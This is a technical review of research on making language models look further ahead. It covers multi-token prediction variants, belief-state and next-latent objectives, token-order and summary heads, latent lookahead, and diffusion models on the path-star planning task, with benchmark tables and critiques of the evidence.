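Multi-token prediction has become common among open-weight models since DeepSeek-V3. Teoh also lists LongCat-Flash, GLM-4.5, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and the MiniMax-M2 series as using it. The prediction windows are short, covering a phrase or part of a line of code, which is far less than the plan of a program. DeepSeek-V3 predicts one extra token, and Teoh cites MiMo-V2-Flash, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-5 as precedents for predicting three.

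DeepSeek says it uses multi-token prediction mainly to improve model quality. It says the objective provides a denser training signal and may let the model prepare its internal states for later tokens, and it treats faster decoding as an additional use. Teoh also cites the MiniMax and Nemotron 3 reports as evidence that adding multi-token prediction gives better accuracy than next-token pretraining alone.

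Speed seems to have become at least as important. It matters especially in reinforcement learning, where a model generates huge numbers of answers during training. Teoh cites Xiaomi's report for this use. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia added a stage after pretraining that brings the extra heads closer to the model's own next-token predictions, so their drafts are more likely to be accepted.

According to Teoh, DeepSeek has since dropped multi-token prediction from one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and instead uses DSpark, a separate drafting module trained after pretraining. If such modules draft well enough, extra prediction heads in pretraining would be justified only if they improved the model's quality. Teoh notes that nobody yet knows how well these modules work on a model that wasn't trained to predict several tokens at once.

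### Noise in the extra loss

Teoh thinks the usual way of training multi-token prediction loses much of its potential benefit, because the correction to an extra head combines a useful term, $p-q$, which moves the head towards the model's own later prediction, with a much noisier term, $q-x$.

To measure the noise, Teoh trained models of four sizes, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with three extra DeepSeek-style modules, on about 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text. The signal-to-noise ratio of $q-x$ was 4.1 times lower than that of $p-q$ in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest. Yet $q-x$ made up about 80 per cent of the correction that reached the trunk. Moving the trunk's output a small step in the direction of $p-q$ reduced the next-token loss, while a small step in the direction of $q-x$ increased it.

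The problem grows with size because the useful signal in $q-x$, the model's own error, shrinks as the model improves, while the randomness in which token appears remains.

Teoh's remedy, Soft-MTP, removes $q-x$ from the correction to the trunk and the extra modules. Computing $p-q$ directly would mean storing two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory. But the ordinary next-token loss already produces $q-x$ for the same token, so Soft-MTP subtracts it there. Let $h$ be the final hidden state behind the next-token prediction $q$, and $h'$ the extra module's hidden state behind its earlier prediction $p$. Training replaces $h$ with

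$$\tilde{h} = h + \mathrm{sg}(h') - h',$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps a value but blocks any correction from passing through it. The last two terms cancel, so the next-token prediction doesn't change. When corrections flow backwards, however, only the final term lets them through, with its sign reversed. The extra module therefore receives $-(q-x)$ along with its usual correction, and only $p-q$ remains.

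The table gives results for the largest model. Teoh removed the model's extra modules and fine-tuned it with ordinary next-token training before testing it on mathematics and coding. Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds.

| Measure | Next-token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |
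| GSM8K | 47.69 | 48.60 | 49.66 |
| MATH-500 | 24.80 | 23.20 | 25.00 |
| HumanEval, pass@64 | 39.02 | 40.85 | 43.90 |
| MBPP, pass@64 | 58.80 | 59.80 | 61.00 |

Soft-MTP beat standard multi-token training on every measure in the table. It also improved speculative decoding slightly, from 1.74 to 1.76 times normal speed on web text. The case for it over plain next-token training is weaker. It solved only one more of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and both forms of multi-token training had worse perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) on this web text at every size Teoh tried.

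The comparison also favours multi-token training, because every model trained on the same number of tokens even though three extra modules added about 26 per cent to the computation per token. A next-token model could have used that computation to train on more text. On the other hand, Teoh gave the extra loss a weight of 1.0, well above DeepSeek's 0.3 and 0.1. Lower weights reduced the damage to next-token prediction in Teoh's smaller tests, so the standard recipe may do less harm in practice than in the table.

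### Where to stop predicting

Cui and colleagues attribute the problem to the fixed prediction window. The next few tokens are easy to predict inside a familiar phrase, but many continuations are plausible where a new idea or statement begins. A head that predicts across such a boundary is trained on a nearly random target, and its errors disrupt the trunk's training.

Cui and colleagues use the original pretrained model to find the boundaries between groups. They calculate the entropy of its next-token prediction at each position and start a new group wherever the entropy jumps by more than a threshold, which they choose so that the average group is as long as the prediction window. Each position predicts only to the end of its group, except the last, which predicts the next group, up to the length of the window.

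The AdaMTP experiments fine-tuned existing models on 10,000 examples with a four-token window, so the results concern adding extra heads to a pretrained model. Averaged over eight benchmarks, standard multi-token training did worse than next-token training on all three models, and AdaMTP did slightly better than both methods.

| Model | Next-token | Standard multi-token | AdaMTP |
|---|---|---|---|
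| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.32 | 35.90 | 36.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.92 | 61.60 | 63.19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.72 | 44.99 | 46.12 |

These gains over next-token training are about half a point or less, and they are averages that include some losses. Gemma scored 66.08 on MBPP with AdaMTP, compared with 70.63 with next-token training. Some of the scores may also reflect answer format more than ability. Before fine-tuning, Gemma scored 24.39 on MMLU, about the level of random guessing among four options, and next-token fine-tuning raised this to 70.73. So few examples can hardly have added that much knowledge, so much of the increase probably came from learning to answer in the expected format.

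The effect on speed was clearer in some cases. On GSM8K, AdaMTP raised the speed-up from 1.65× to 2.12× for Llama and from 2.38× to 2.75× for Gemma, but barely changed it for Qwen. Both methods used the same decoding procedure, so the difference comes from training.

The poor results for standard multi-token training here are compatible with the gains in pretraining. Gloeckle and colleagues also found no clear benefit when they switched the pretrained Llama 2 to four-token prediction, and its HumanEval score fell from 31.4 to 27.9. They suspect the new loss disrupts a network that has already adapted to next-token prediction.

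### Foresight or denser supervision?

A programmer who writes `import heapq` at the top of a Python file has usually decided to use a priority queue further down. If multi-token prediction teaches foresight, it should help most with tokens like `heapq`, which depend on code that comes later. But the extra heads also give the trunk several targets per position instead of one, so the model might improve simply because it learns more about Python from the same files.

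Either explanation could account for a higher benchmark score, because a program needs many correct choices in a row. If a problem involves ten difficult tokens and a model gets each right 90 per cent of the time, it solves the problem about 35 per cent of the time. At 91 per cent per token, that rises to about 39 per cent. A gain as large as the one on MBPP could therefore come from slightly better knowledge of the language, with no more lookahead.

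The shrinking gains with more data could reflect either denser supervision or better foresight. Extra targets should matter most when text is scarce, but a gain in foresight would also shrink if next-token training eventually learns to look ahead given enough text.

Teoh's experiment offers some evidence against the simplest version of the density explanation. The real future tokens enter the correction only through $q-x$, and the trunk did better without that term. The remaining term, $p-q$, trained the model to anticipate its own later predictions, which is much closer to lookahead. However, $p-q$ still supplies a rich extra target at every position. The DeepSeek-style modules also read the true tokens in between, so some of the anticipation can happen in the modules rather than the trunk.

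AdaMTP's results complicate the foresight explanation. Gloeckle and colleagues give the example of a text that runs 1 2 3 4 5 and then continues with either A B C or X Y Z. AdaMTP would remove the attempts to predict the branch from 3 and 4, and keep those from 5. The removed attempts require the most foresight, yet scores improved without them. This may be because many branches in real text can't be predicted in advance, or because fine-tuning is too short for a model to learn from such attempts.

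Several controls would separate the explanations better:

- Keep the number of extra targets fixed and change only their distance. One extra head could predict the token two, four or eight places ahead. Gloeckle and colleagues widened the window and added targets at the same time, so their results can't separate the two effects.
- Give a next-token model equally rich targets that contain nothing about later tokens, such as a larger model's full probability distribution for the next token. If this produces the same gain on code, foresight isn't needed to explain it.
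- Let the next-token model use the same total computation, by training it on more text.
- Measure the improvement token by token. Foresight predicts gains at imports, function arguments and other early commitments, while denser supervision predicts gains on difficult tokens generally.
- Block the extra corrections before they reach the trunk. Any gain that survives must come from somewhere else, such as the shared output matrix.

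## Can a model be trained to represent the whole remaining text?

Multi-token prediction needs a separate prediction for each extra token, so in practice the window stays short. Another approach is to train the network's summary at each position to contain everything in the text so far that could matter later, however far ahead. Such a summary is called a belief state, a term from research on decision-making for a record of the past so complete that the original observations would add nothing to it.

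Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, define it for text. A vector $v$ is a belief state for the beginning $x_{1:t}$ if some function $g$, which may use random numbers, can turn $v$ alone into continuations with the right probabilities:

$$g(v) \sim P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}).$$

Suppose a language has only two texts, A C A and B C B, which are equally common. The second letter is always C, so a next-token predictor can compute the same vector after A as after B and still predict C perfectly. To predict the third letter, it can use attention to look back at the first. Its loss is as low as possible, 1 bit for the first letter and zero for the others. Yet its vector after the first letter isn't a belief state, because it doesn't indicate whether the text will end in A or B.

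Predicting more tokens doesn't necessarily help, for the same reason as in Ahn and colleagues' seven-bit example. Hu and colleagues use a language whose only texts are D A A, D B B, S A B and S B A. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B, so separate heads can predict the correct probabilities without recording whether the text began with D or S.

These examples prove only that a model can reach the lowest loss without forming a belief state at every position, and a trained network may form one anyway. Hu and colleagues cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who found that ordinary transformers represent belief states, though not compactly.

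A belief state doesn't guarantee lookahead either. In the path-star task, a vector that only stored the list of edges and the goal would qualify as a belief state. The definition doesn't limit how much computation $g$ can use, so the entire search for the first step could happen in $g$.

### Predicting from both ends

The Belief State Transformer has two encoders. The forward encoder $F$ turns the beginning of a text into a vector, and the backward encoder $B$ does the same for the ending, reading from right to left. A small output module receives only these two vectors. It predicts the token just after the beginning and the token just before the ending. Given "The cat" and "the mat" from "The cat sat on the mat", it has to predict "sat" and "on". The loss is

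$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log T_n(x_{t+1}\mid F(x_{1:t}),B(x_{t+k:T}))-\log T_p(x_{t+k-1}\mid F(x_{1:t}),B(x_{t+k:T}))\big],$$

where $T_n$ is the head for the next token, $T_p$ is the head for the previous token, and $k$ sets the size of the gap.

Training uses every pair of a beginning and an ending with at least one token missing between them. A story of 256 tokens has about 33,000 such pairs. Each encoder needs to process the story just once, so only the small output module has to run for every pair.

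The model can still generate text when it isn't given an ending, because some of its training pairs have an empty one. The backward encoder always produces the same vector for an empty ending, so developers can compute that vector once, remove the backward encoder and generate text from left to right as usual.

The previous-token head is what requires a belief state. The backward encoder never reads the beginning, so everything the head can use about the beginning has to pass through $F(x_{1:t})$. Suppose the head's predictions are perfect. We can then start with an empty ending, draw the last token of the text, add it to the ending, draw the token before it, and continue until the gap is full. This is the chain rule in reverse:

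$$P(x_{t+1:T}\mid x_{1:t})=\prod_{i=t+1}^{T}P(x_i\mid x_{1:t},\,x_{i+1:T}).$$

The head supplies every factor of the continuation's probability, so the forward vector alone is enough to generate the whole continuation. This makes the vector a belief state. In the language with A C A and B C B, the head has to predict the last letter from the first, so the forward encoder can't give A and B the same vector.

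The proof assumes perfect predictions. In a long document, the vector would have to record every name, figure and unfinished argument that might come up again, but a vector of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. A real network will have to leave things out, and we can't tell from the theorem what it will omit.

### Star graphs and short stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not formally prove that the first step of the path-star task is hard to learn. Hu and colleagues provide part of a proof by relating the task to parity, the problem of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They picture two paths side by side, where each bit determines whether the paths cross before the next node. The correct first step then depends on whether the number of crossings is odd or even. Gradient descent is bad at learning parity because a solution that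 ignores even one bit does no better than guessing. But parity is hard only for long strings, and a path of five nodes has at most three crossings, so the proof doesn't explain why models fail on short paths.

Hu and colleagues trained six-layer models on 8 million examples of each of three graph shapes. The graphs had two paths of five nodes, five paths of five nodes, or two paths of twenty nodes. The Belief State Transformer solved all three, while teacherless training solved only the smallest in these tests. The other baselines, including fill-in-the-middle training, did no better than picking a path at random. Fill-in-the-middle training puts part of the ending before the text so that an ordinary next-token model can read it first.

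The model needed both the previous-token prediction and the backward encoder. When either was removed, it went back to guessing among the paths. This may be because the objective breaks the search into steps that the model can learn separately. On the path S–D–E–F, a model given the question and the ending F can find the previous token, E, with one lookup. Given the ending E F, it can find D with one more. Most of Frydenlund's successful changes to the task also broke the search into such steps.

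Hu and colleagues then trained small networks to read the rest of the path from the model's first hidden state. These networks could recover every node, whereas an ordinary model's state held only part of the path. Nodes near the goal became readable earlier in training than nodes near the start, the same order that Bachmann and Nagarajan saw with teacherless training.

The evidence from stories is weaker. Hu and colleagues trained an 80-million-parameter Belief State Transformer on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, and compared it with a fill-in-the-middle model of similar size. Each model received the first 50 and last 100 tokens of 100 unseen stories and wrote the middle. GPT-4, used as the judge, chose the Belief State Transformer's version 64 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of 54 to 74. The fill-in-the-middle model's stories were often repetitive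 and joined the ending abruptly.

The Belief State Transformer also beat the baseline when it was given no ending. But it had generated many candidate stories and used its previous-token head to choose among them. When Hu and colleagues used the next-token head to choose instead, the stories often stopped abruptly, like the baseline's. At least some of the advantage therefore came from having a second way to score finished text. The baseline also wasn't an ordinary next-token model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether belief states improve plain left-to-right generation.

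The original design also trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary GPT model on TinyStories, and its next-token loss was worse, at 1.013 compared with 0.929. Hu and colleagues later made the two encoders share their parameters, used only 2 per cent of the pairs and put most of the weight on ordinary next-token prediction. This version had a loss of 0.926 and trained about four times more slowly than GPT. But all the star-graph and story results come from the original version, so we don't know how much of its planning ability the faster version keeps.

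### A belief state from one-step predictions

Several of the same researchers later found a way to do without the second encoder. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues train a small extra network to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the true next token:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=p_\psi(h_t,\,x_{t+1}).$$

In the language with A C A and B C B, the hidden state after A C has to differ from the one after B C, since the next letter differs. The small network must predict that state using only C and the hidden state at the first letter, so the hidden state there has to record whether the letter was A or B.

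The same argument covers texts of any length. If the next-token head and the small network are both perfect, one can draw a token from $h_t$, update the state, draw another token and continue to the end. The hidden state $h_t$ is then a belief state, even though each prediction is only one step ahead. DeepSeek's sequential modules also receive the true next token, but they can attend to the earlier text, so the hidden state doesn't need to hold everything required to predict the rest.

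In practice, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues apply the small network several times in a row and compare each predicted state with the real one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\text{SmoothL1}\big(\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+i}],\,\hat h_{t+i}\big)\right].$$

SmoothL1 measures the distance between vectors, and $\mathrm{sg}$ stops gradients from flowing through the target, so the model can't lower the loss by making its later states easier to predict. Another term compares the next-token probabilities computed from the real and predicted states. The theory requires only $d=1$, and the extra steps are meant to give a richer training signal.

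The method adds a small feed-forward network during training, but the model can generate text without it. Besides the near-perfect path-star results, the paper reports gains over next-token training in reasoning and language modelling. Developers can also use the network for speculative decoding, drafting tokens for as many steps as they choose, which made generation up to 3.3 times faster.

### Predicting a rough description of what follows

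A belief state has to support exact predictions of the entire continuation. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use a much less demanding objective. They add one extra head that predicts a summary of the coming text, and remove the head after training. They tried two kinds of summary.

The simpler one is a bag of words, a list of which tokens appear in an upcoming window, ignoring their order and how often each appears. If a story continues "the dog chased the ball", the head should give high scores to "dog", "chased" and "ball" wherever they occur in the window. Rarer words can count for more in the loss. The windows extend 12 or 100 tokens ahead.

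The learned summary comes from a second language model that reads text from right to left. At each point, this reverse model has read everything from $x_{t+2}$ to the end and has to predict $x_{t+1}$. Its hidden state $g(x_{\ge t+2})$ then becomes the target for the extra head $A$ of the ordinary model, which has read only the text up to $x_t$:

$$\big\lVert A(x_{\le t})-g(x_{\ge t+2})\big\rVert^2.$$

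With a squared error, the best prediction is the average of the target over all possible continuations, so unpredictable details tend to cancel out. A bag of words doesn't filter out irrelevant tokens in this way. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on sequences made of unrelated groups, each listing several children before their parent. The bag of words sped up learning only when there were six or fewer groups, while the learned summary sped it up for every number of groups they tried. All the methods eventually learned the task.

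The learned summary needs a reverse model of the same size as the main one, trained on the same data, which roughly doubles the computation. Mahajan and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The learned summary raised five of six benchmark scores by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points over next-token training and lowered the sixth, GSM8K, by 1.1. The largest gain was on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, but a model that predicted one extra token scored equally well there. In 3-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-style modules beat the learned summary on most tasks.

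A next-token model with the same total computation could have been larger, so the comparison favours the summary. Mahajan and colleagues argue that this matters less now that developers are running short of text rather than computing power. When they trained 8-billion-parameter models for 20 passes over the same 50 billion tokens, every objective that predicted later text beat next-token training on average. This would make sense if the extra targets mainly helped the model learn more from the same text.

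*Token order prediction* also uses a single extra head, and its target is a ranking of the coming tokens by how soon each one first appears. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji give a token that first appears $d$ places ahead the score $W-d$, where $W$ is the size of the window. Tokens that don't appear in the window get a score of minus infinity. The loss compares these scores $y_t$ with the head's own scores $\hat y_t$:

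$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOP}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}(y_t)\cdot\log \mathrm{softmax}(\hat y_t).$$

For the earlier path S–D–E–F, just before the model writes D, the target weights are 0.67 for D, 0.24 for E and 0.09 for F. As with parallel multi-token heads, the model can't get E and F by copying edges.

Token order prediction adds only one output matrix, whatever the size of the window, whereas multi-token prediction needs a transformer layer for every extra token. Zuhri and colleagues set the window to the full length of the training sequence and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 104 billion tokens of educational web text. At the largest size, token order prediction beat next-token training on most standard benchmarks. By far the biggest gain was on TriviaQA, from 24.3 to 30.9, which tests factual knowledge and hardly requires planning.

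Results at that size were mixed after further training on mathematics or code. The GSM8K score rose from 53.5 to 55.6, while the MATH score fell from 21.7 to 20.4. With 16 attempts per problem, the MBPP score rose from 44.6 to 48.5 and the HumanEval score fell from 36.2 to 34.5. If the ranking had taught the model to plan programs, both coding scores should have improved.

*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) groups both methods with next-concept prediction, in which the model predicts concepts that each cover several tokens. It presents all three as ways to get more information out of each training step. That description fits the TriviaQA result and the gains on repeated data better than the idea that the models learn to look further ahead.

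### Letting the model work on the future before it answers

All the methods so far change only training. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, also change how the model generates text. Their method, latent lookahead, gives the network extra steps before it commits to a token. At a chosen position, the network feeds its own hidden state back in as if it were the next token, and repeats this $\tau$ times without choosing any words. Training requires the first of these states to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after, and so on:

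$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}\log p_\theta\big(x_{i+j}\mid x_{\le i},\,z_1,\dots,z_\tau\big),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_\tau$ are the added states. They can attend to each other in both directions, so the model can revise its first prediction in light of its later ones. It then chooses the next token from the revised first state.

Sudoku shows why representing the whole remaining text could help. The rules for a cell's row and column might allow either 1 or 3. If a later cell in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1. An ordinary model has to fill the first cell in a single pass, before it has written anything about the later one.

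Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch. In the Sudoku tests, $\tau$ covered the whole solution, and in ProsQA, a test of finding connections in a graph, it covered the reasoning chain. One baseline used the same number of pause tokens, which give the model extra computation but no prediction of later tokens.

| Accuracy (%) | Added states ($\tau$) | Next-token | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
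|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 19 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 70 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 5 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |

The gain on mazes was only three points, from 18.5 to 21.5 per cent, or about six of the 200 test mazes.

The extra computation accounts for only part of the improvement. An ordinary 32-layer model reached 80 per cent on the small Sudoku, while latent lookahead reached 89 per cent with about the same computation. A version that ran the same extra steps but trained only the last one to predict a token also did worse than the full method.

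But the steps have to run one after another, so training needs about $\tau$ extra passes through the network. Generation also slows down wherever the model uses the steps.

The gains almost vanished when Noci and colleagues added the method to pretrained models by fine-tuning. With OLMo-2, a model with about a billion parameters, the GSM8K score rose from 38.0 to 39.0 with four added states and was 37.9 with six. They suggest that pretrained models may have already learned to look ahead. That's possible, but their Sudoku result with Qwen2.5-0.5B doesn't fit this explanation well. The model did very badly at Sudoku after ordinary fine-tuning, so it still had plenty of lookahead to learn, yet latent lookahead didn't improve its score. It may be hard to teach a network latent lookahead after pretraining.

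### Does predicting further ahead help?

On puzzles, a model can clearly be trained to represent the whole remaining text. Zuhri and colleagues tested parallel multi-token heads on star graphs with three paths of five nodes. Models trained to predict two tokens found the right path 59 per cent of the time, and models trained to predict four always found it. Mahajan and colleagues found that predicting one extra token wasn't enough on graphs with two paths of six or eight nodes, but predicting a bag of words covering the whole path gave perfect accuracy on both. Noci and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with $\tau$ under latent lookahead but levelled off under ordinary multi-token training.

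Mahajan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for ordinary pretraining. They kept a single extra head and changed only its target, which is close to the control that Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments lacked. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter models. For code and mathematics, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions.

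| Target of the extra head | MBPP | HumanEval+ | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (next-token training) | 65.7 | 47.8 | 71.6 | 34.2 | 53.1 | 71.8 |
| Token after next | 67.2 | 54.1 | 67.8 | 30.9 | 55.2 | 73.6 |
| Random token, 4-token window | 65.8 | 50.8 | 63.9 | 27.7 | 49.4 | 72.2 |
| Random token, 12-token window | 62.3 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 28.7 | 51.2 | 71.0 |
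| Random token, 32-token window | 61.1 | 45.9 | 59.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 | 56.4 |
| Bag of words, 12-token window | 66.9 | 50.8 | 69.9 | 33.1 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
| Bag of words, 100-token window | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.4 | 33.1 | 45.9 | 66.2 |
| Learned summary of all later text | 68.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 35.1 | 55.9 | 76.6 |

Predicting individual tokens further ahead made the models worse. With a 32-token window, every score was lower than with plain next-token training. Choosing the target at random probably adds noise too, so distance may not fully explain the drop.

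Lengthening the bag of words from 12 to 100 tokens raised the GSM8K score by 1.5 points, back to about the level of next-token training, but lowered ARC-Challenge by 10 points and ARC-Easy by 7.5.

Small differences in the table may not mean much. Mahajan and colleagues average over three seeds, but most of the standard errors on ARC are 0.000, which would be very unlikely with three separately trained models. The seeds probably affect only how the models sampled their answers, so the standard errors would leave out variation between training runs.

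The learned summary did best overall. Its target depends on all the later text, but the summary may consist mostly of information about the next few tokens. The reverse model learns to predict only the token just before the text it has read, and nearby words are usually the best clue. If the text continues "York is crowded in summer", the word "York" alone is enough to predict "New". Researchers could test whether nearby tokens are sufficient by letting the reverse model read only the next dozen and checking whether the gains remain.

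Token order prediction has a similar problem, which follows from its loss formula. The loss applies a softmax to the scores, so a token's weight falls by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, with each step further ahead. If the coming tokens are all different and the window is large, the next token gets 63 per cent of the weight and the first four together get 98 per cent. Widening the window from 4 to 4,096 tokens therefore barely changes the target.

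This would explain what Zuhri and colleagues saw when they varied the window in 340-million-parameter models. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, was 37.4 per cent with a window of 4, 38.7 with 16 and 37.1 with 4,096, compared with 36.4 for next-token training. They suggest that different tasks benefit from different amounts of lookahead, but the models were trained on almost the same lookahead target at every window size.

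Next-latent prediction differs from both because its targets are nearby but its theoretical horizon is unlimited. Each hidden state has to contain the information needed to predict the next one, and so on through the text. Information about later text can therefore reach earlier states one step at a time, so the distance to the target is a poor guide to how far ahead a model might learn to look.

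None of these benchmarks measures long-range behaviour directly. ARC requires only choosing an answer, and the coding problems mostly require a short function. A better test would measure whether a model can plant a clue early in a story and use it at the end, or choose a data structure that suits code it will write several pages later. The TinyStories comparison comes closest, but its stories are at most 256 tokens long. So far, longer targets have improved planning only on puzzles that require it.

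## Do diffusion language models plan further ahead?

The methods discussed so far all write from left to right, even when they are trained to predict text further ahead. Masked diffusion language models learn to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so they can write the end of a sentence before its beginning. On some puzzles they do much better than next-token models. But the most detailed comparison so far suggests that they do better because they can start wherever the puzzle is easiest, which lets them avoid looking ahead.

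### Hiding and restoring tokens

Take the sentence "She works as an accountant", and count each word as one token. To train on it, a program draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, then hides each token with probability $t$. At a rate of 0.4 it hides two of the five tokens on average, so the network might receive

`She ___ as ___ accountant`

and have to give probabilities for "works" and "an". Its attention runs in both directions, so it can use "accountant" to predict "an". A next-token model has to anticipate the noun to get the article right, but here the noun is already visible.

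Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, write the loss in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x^{(t)}}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\ \text{hidden}}\log p_\theta\big(x_k\mid x^{(t)}\big)\right],$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the partly hidden text. The factor $1/t$ makes up for the different numbers of hidden tokens. At a rate of 0.2 the program hides one token on average and gives it a weight of 5. At 0.8 it hides four, each with a weight of 1.25. The total weight is 5 either way.

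To generate text, the model starts with the question and a row of blanks. At every step it predicts all the blanks at once, and the program keeps one or more of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank. If someone asks what Maria does at the tax office, the answer could develop like this:

1. `___ ___ ___ ___ accountant`
2. `___ ___ ___ an accountant`
3. `She ___ ___ an accountant`
4. `She ___ as an accountant`
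5. `She works as an accountant`

In the original design, the program chooses the next position at random, but in practice it usually chooses the one where the model is most confident. Filling several blanks per step is faster, but *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) notes that this relies on predicting each blank separately, which can produce mismatched words like "New Angeles".

### Next-token prediction in every order

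The masked loss is closely related to ordinary next-token prediction. The chain rule works in any order, so we can also calculate the probability of the sentence by starting with "accountant", then predicting "an" given "accountant", and so on. Five tokens have 120 possible orders. If $\sigma$ is one of them, chosen at random, the masked loss equals the average

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(i)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(i-1)}\big)\right].$$

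We can check this for a single prediction, such as "an" given "She", "as" and "accountant". Those three words come first in one tenth of the orders, and in half of these "an" comes next, so the prediction has a weight of 1/20. Under masking, the program hides exactly "works" and "an" with probability $t^2(1-t)^3$. Multiplying by $1/t$ and averaging over all rates gives

$$\int_0^1 t\,(1-t)^3\,dt = \frac{1}{20}.$$

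The same calculation works for every other prediction. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proves the equivalence in general. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study what makes masked training difficult.

Because the average includes every order, the model learns to predict a word from what comes before it, what comes after it, or both. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an example, LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA was better than GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse.

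As with the other objectives, a perfect diffusion model would have no advantage over a perfect next-token model. Any difference in planning must therefore come from what real networks learn or from the order in which they generate text.

Training on every order also means learning many more problems. A five-token text has 80 combinations of a hidden token and a visible context, of which next-token training uses five. Those five get about 11 per cent of the weight in the masked loss. In a thousand-token text, the left-to-right problems get only about two millionths of the weight.

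### Writing in blocks

In practice, diffusion models rarely generate tokens in a completely free order. They often divide the output into blocks and work from left to right, finishing each block before starting the next. Within a block, they can fill in the tokens in any order.

If a block ends just after "an" in the example, the model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant", so it needs the same lookahead as a next-token model. Larger blocks make this less common. Ni and colleagues used blocks of 32 tokens in most of their tests, and Google's DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256.

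### From the goal back to the start

In the path-star task, a model must pick the one path from a centre that leads to a named goal, and almost all the difficulty is in the first step. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used this task to compare diffusion and next-token training on nearly identical networks. Both had 12 layers, about 21.5 million parameters, and the same optimiser and batch size. The next-token version used one-way attention and ordinary next-token training and decoding.

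Trainin and colleagues trained each network without repeating any examples. They stopped when the network wrote more than 95 per cent of test paths without error on ten consecutive checks, or after 50 million examples. The test set had 20,000 problems, and they repeated each run with ten random seeds.

Both networks could learn the task, but as the graphs grew, the number of examples needed rose much faster for the next-token network. Trainin and colleagues describe the difference as exponential. On some larger graphs the next-token network reached the limit of 50 million examples without converging. Networks of other sizes showed the same gap, and so did Mamba, a next-token network without attention.

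The next-token networks did learn the task, although Frydenlund's had failed on the standard format even with 100 million examples. Trainin and colleagues attribute the networks' success to computing the loss on the description of the graph as well as on the answer. When they removed the loss on the description, next-token training failed. They don't know exactly why including it helps. Most nodes appear in two edges, so learning to predict the list of edges may give the network practice in matching edges that share a node. Still, next-token training can solve the original puzzle, though it needs a lot of data.

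Trainin and colleagues recorded which blank the diffusion network filled at each step to see how it solved the task. It almost always started at the goal and worked back towards the centre. On the path S–D–E–F, it would fill in F, then E, then D, so E and F were already in place when it predicted D.

The method became much less accurate when the network had to fill many blanks at once. On graphs with two paths of twenty nodes, it got 99.96 per cent of nodes right when it wrote one per step and 99.57 per cent with two. Accuracy fell to 75.55 per cent with four per step and 35.55 per cent with eight, where it was about 4 per cent in the middle of the path. A network that had worked out the whole path internally could have written it in a few large steps, so this one seems to depend on having its earlier answers as input.

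Generating the path in blocks also changed the order in which the network filled in the nodes. Trainin and colleagues had it write a ten-node path in two blocks of five. It filled the first block from left to right, because the nodes it would normally have started from, those nearest the goal, were in the second block. It then filled the second block backward from the goal, as usual.

### Foresight or an easier place to start?

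Trainin and colleagues tested this directly with three versions of the task that remove the diffusion network's choice of an easier route, or give the next-token network an easy route too:

- Both networks write the path in reverse, so each step takes a single lookup.
- Both networks predict only the first step after the centre, so neither can write the later nodes first.
- Both networks receive the first step as a hint and only have to continue the path.

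In each version, the two kinds of network needed about the same number of examples. The second version matters most here, because a diffusion network that had learned from its training to look further ahead should have found the first step with fewer examples. It didn't, so its advantage on the full task comes from being able to start at the easy end. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models "did not actually learn to 'lookahead'".

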